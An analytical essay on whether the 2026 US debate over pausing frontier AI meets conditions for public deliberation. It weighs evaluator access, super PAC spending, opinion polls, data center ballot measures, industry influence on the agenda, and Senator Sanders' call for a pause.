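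The missing evidence matters because much of it concerns models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined public models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these models' abilities were also getting harder to measure.

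METR has shown some independence. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator can therefore contradict a company in public, at least if the company gives it access.

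The companies still choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, although both had endorsed editorial independence in September. Anthropic replied that the report did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not ask to approve the full text.

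Even with better access, the science would still be weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, says she thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standard claims that an auditor could prove false. She wants companies to share the evidence first, so that experts can develop standards from it.

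News reports also add errors. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of one model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) described this as "halting development of its most advanced AI models". The headline of Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also said the company had halted its next model, although the article described the delay correctly. Someone who read only these two lines would think a major laboratory had begun a pause.

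Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine companies that refuse. It has to protect trade secrets, so ordinary Europeans may not see much more of the evidence than Americans do, but officials who don't work for the companies can now insist on seeing it.

### Who pays to influence the debate?

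Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate its spending with a candidate. The table's totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers include | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
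| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

Sledge (2026) analysed the networks' filings with the Federal Election Commission for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to a summary of the analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. Bores wrote New York's AI law and was running for a seat in Manhattan. NDTV Profit later reported slightly higher figures, $15 million for him and $8 million against. He lost even though more was spent for him than against him. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

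Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence because many of its candidates had safe seats. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections. Together the two networks spent less than 1% of the total raised for the elections, which Arab 48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) puts at more than $16 billion. But $8 million is a lot of money in one primary, and the threat of it alone could make a legislator cautious.

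The filings do not name every donor. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept. HR NEWS (2026) notes in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that the side seeking tougher rules also has a transparency problem. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts contributions from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million, counting nonprofits that can hide their donors.

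Both sides defend their spending. Zac Moffatt, a strategist for Leading the Future, said the group supported innovation and "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that the money not be used in elections, according to Arab 48, while Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when critics accused it of trying to capture regulators.

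OpenAI's position is harder to reconcile with its president's donations. In September the company was calling for mandatory national safety requirements, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Brockman and his wife had already given $25 million to a network that favours light regulation. That month he backed out of giving another $25 million, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

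Campaign spending rules could be much stricter, as they are in Britain. A group that is not a political party may spend less than £1 million on campaigning in a general election there, which is less than a tenth of what Public First spent on Bores alone.

Shares are a much larger financial interest than donations. Anthropic went public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). A policy that raised this valuation by 1% would be worth about $15 billion to shareholders, more than 200 times what Public First spent on the elections.

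Hot Air concludes that Amodei wants regulation that depends on evaluators with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Evaluators should disclose such ties, but the claim that Anthropic and its circle directly control these institutions is overstated, and METR's doubts about the early warning threshold are evidence against it. Amodei's interests also conflict, since Anthropic warned investors before the listing that pauses could delay its revenue.

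### What do Americans think of a pause?

Most Americans want AI development to be more careful, but support for a pause depends on how the question is worded. When the Future of Life Institute's letter came out in 2023, YouGov found that 58% to 61% supported a pause across different wordings. Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question that April and found 51% in favour.

| Pollster and date | Sample | What people were choosing between | Result |
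|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Supporting or opposing a pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or speed even with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% only once proven safe, or never |

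Someone who accepts slower progress in exchange for safety rules may still oppose a stop, though a campaigner could cite Gallup's 80% as support for slowing AI down. The Institute's 64% combines people who want an exit condition with people who want a permanent ban, and it doesn't show what they would give up. None of these questions mentioned that China might continue or that new medicines might arrive later, and either point could change the answers.

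All three polls predate the attack on Hugging Face. The polls in the news since the elections mostly measured worry about AI. NDTV Profit reported that two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The word "moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. Neither result shows how many people would support a pause.

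Polls also give different impressions of how much the issue matters to voters. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. Yet shortly before the elections, HR NEWS found that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes. Both findings can be true because a voter can call many issues major factors but rank only one first. The exit question also combined AI with data centers, so it counted people who cared only about data centers' effect on their electricity bills.

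### What did the data center votes mean?

Voters approved 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centers in November, according to Giella. Bernie Sanders called this "an unmistakable message" to Congress. The votes are strong evidence that people don't want data centers nearby, and they fit a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed building one in their area. But they are weak evidence of support for an AI pause, because the campaigns were largely about power bills and noise. HR NEWS also attributes the backlash more to electric bills than to abstract fears about AI.

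A resident who uses a chatbot every day can still vote against a noisy data center next door, and one who fears superintelligence might accept a quiet one that pays for its own power. A company turned away by one county can also build in the next and train the same model there. The communities that voted were not a random sample of the country, and they probably had more opposition than average, as with the feedback forms in Britain's GM crops debate.

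The votes do count in the debate's favour on another condition, because residents considered a specific proposal that affected them and their answer had legal force. They have had no comparable say on frontier training.

### Who sets the agenda?

The AI companies have strongly influenced which questions the public discusses. Amodei welcomed more time for public deliberation and wrote that society must have a say in "how this technology is used". Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people. This complaint about the agenda is fair, because a debate about how to use superintelligence assumes that someone will build it. Lovely is also sure that voters would reject the attempt, but the polls do not show this.

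Companies also help write the laws. The public learned about Anthropic's draft bill because it leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

Europe used a more open procedure for its code of practice on general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with input from more than 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. They published several drafts, so critics could see what changed and the wider public could comment before the text was final. Companies still lobbied hard, and a pause was not on the agenda.

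The companies disagree about slowing down. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI both want to slow AI development without stopping it, and Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown, ABC News reported. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the day after Amodei's November essay, Jeff Bezos presented Amazon's Ergo, a model that anyone can download and modify. Nobody could recall the downloaded copies if a pause began later.

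Even people who agree on the danger can avoid saying what should be done about it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that humanity could lose control of superintelligence and urged the industry to take "meaningfully different actions". The statistician William Fithian, who co-wrote the proposal for a hardwired pause, pointed out on social media that Wang had not promised that Meta would slow down. Fithian wants developers to stop training new frontier models at once, negotiate with China and use the time to "deliberate broadly about how to proceed", as quoted by Common Dreams.

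People also disagree about how much to hand over to AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic expected humanity to give some decisions to superintelligent systems. Amodei, the company's CEO, denied wanting to hand government over to AI, though he thinks AI should have more freedom in tasks such as driving a car. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Neither side has said which decisions about handing over control the public would get to make.

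### Those who think the danger overstated

Some critics reject the premise of the debate. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the real danger is the people who control the software. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who can build powerful models, because they think such restrictions would concentrate power.

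The argument that adoption is slow does little to address the fear of recursive self-improvement, which could happen inside a few companies that adopt their own models immediately. In a reasoned debate, both sides would say what they expect in the next year. METR's finding of a doubled pace is a good subject for such predictions, because Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the measurement and still expect little change outside the laboratories.

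Others accept the danger but distrust the proposed remedy. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to shut it down. His objection also applies to a pause, because someone has to decide when it ends.

### What has Washington said since the elections?

On 2 December, Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The phrase had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January, when Democrats will control the Senate.

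Sanders gave reasons that others could examine. He compared AI companies to a toy maker or a restaurant, which the authorities would stop from selling products that hurt people. He acknowledged that the fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". His argument leaves out the downsides of waiting, which are minimal in a toy recall.

His choice of experts was also one-sided. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate for an outcome about that bad was 5%. Many may have changed their minds since, and 5% would still be a lot, but senators should have heard both figures. Sanders also cited a claim by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there were more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November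 than in the previous six months combined, but a pause on new models would not stop attackers from using existing ones.

Some Democrats want to move faster, including Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who called for an urgent pause and said it "can't wait until 2027". But a Democratic majority would not necessarily support a pause. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future's Democratic arm backed Representative Jared Moskowitz of Florida, who kept his seat. Republicans are also divided, since Public First supported several of them. The networks mainly disagree about whether federal rules should override state laws, which concerns regulation rather than a pause.

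The White House has not changed its approach. Three days after the elections, ETV Bharat still described the Trump administration as encouraging AI companies to police themselves. The president could still veto a pause, so public opinion could lead to a decision, but only with great difficulty. No government body has promised to respond to the conclusions of a public deliberation on the subject.

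### What could improve within months?

| Condition | Verdict | A feasible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Information the public can check | Partly met | Let an outside body review every redaction |
| Interests and disagreements disclosed | Partly met | Make witnesses list their shares and funding before they testify |
| An agenda not set by one side | Partly met | Hold hearings that compare a pause, permanent rules and no new restrictions |
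| Inclusion of those affected | Unmet | Commission a deliberative poll |
| Enough time | Unmet | Set a date for a vote, and consider a short pause until then |
| A route to decisions | Partly met | Promise a written reply and a vote |

Congress could make most of these improvements without the president. In January, the new committee chairs can choose different witnesses and ask about their finances. Either chamber can schedule its own debates. A better opinion poll would take only a few weeks. Researchers could ask half the sample about a pause "until AI is proven safe" and the other half about a pause "even if China continues". If each half had 1,500 people and opinion was close to evenly divided, a gap of more than about 3.6 percentage points would probably be due to the wording rather than chance.

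Time is the hardest condition to improve. If Anthropic's models keep improving at twice their earlier rate, they will improve as much during a year of deliberation as they previously did in two years. Across METR's range, the equivalent would be between 16 months and three years. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic's six-week delay would cover about an eighth of a year-long deliberation, and it ends before the new Congress could organise one.
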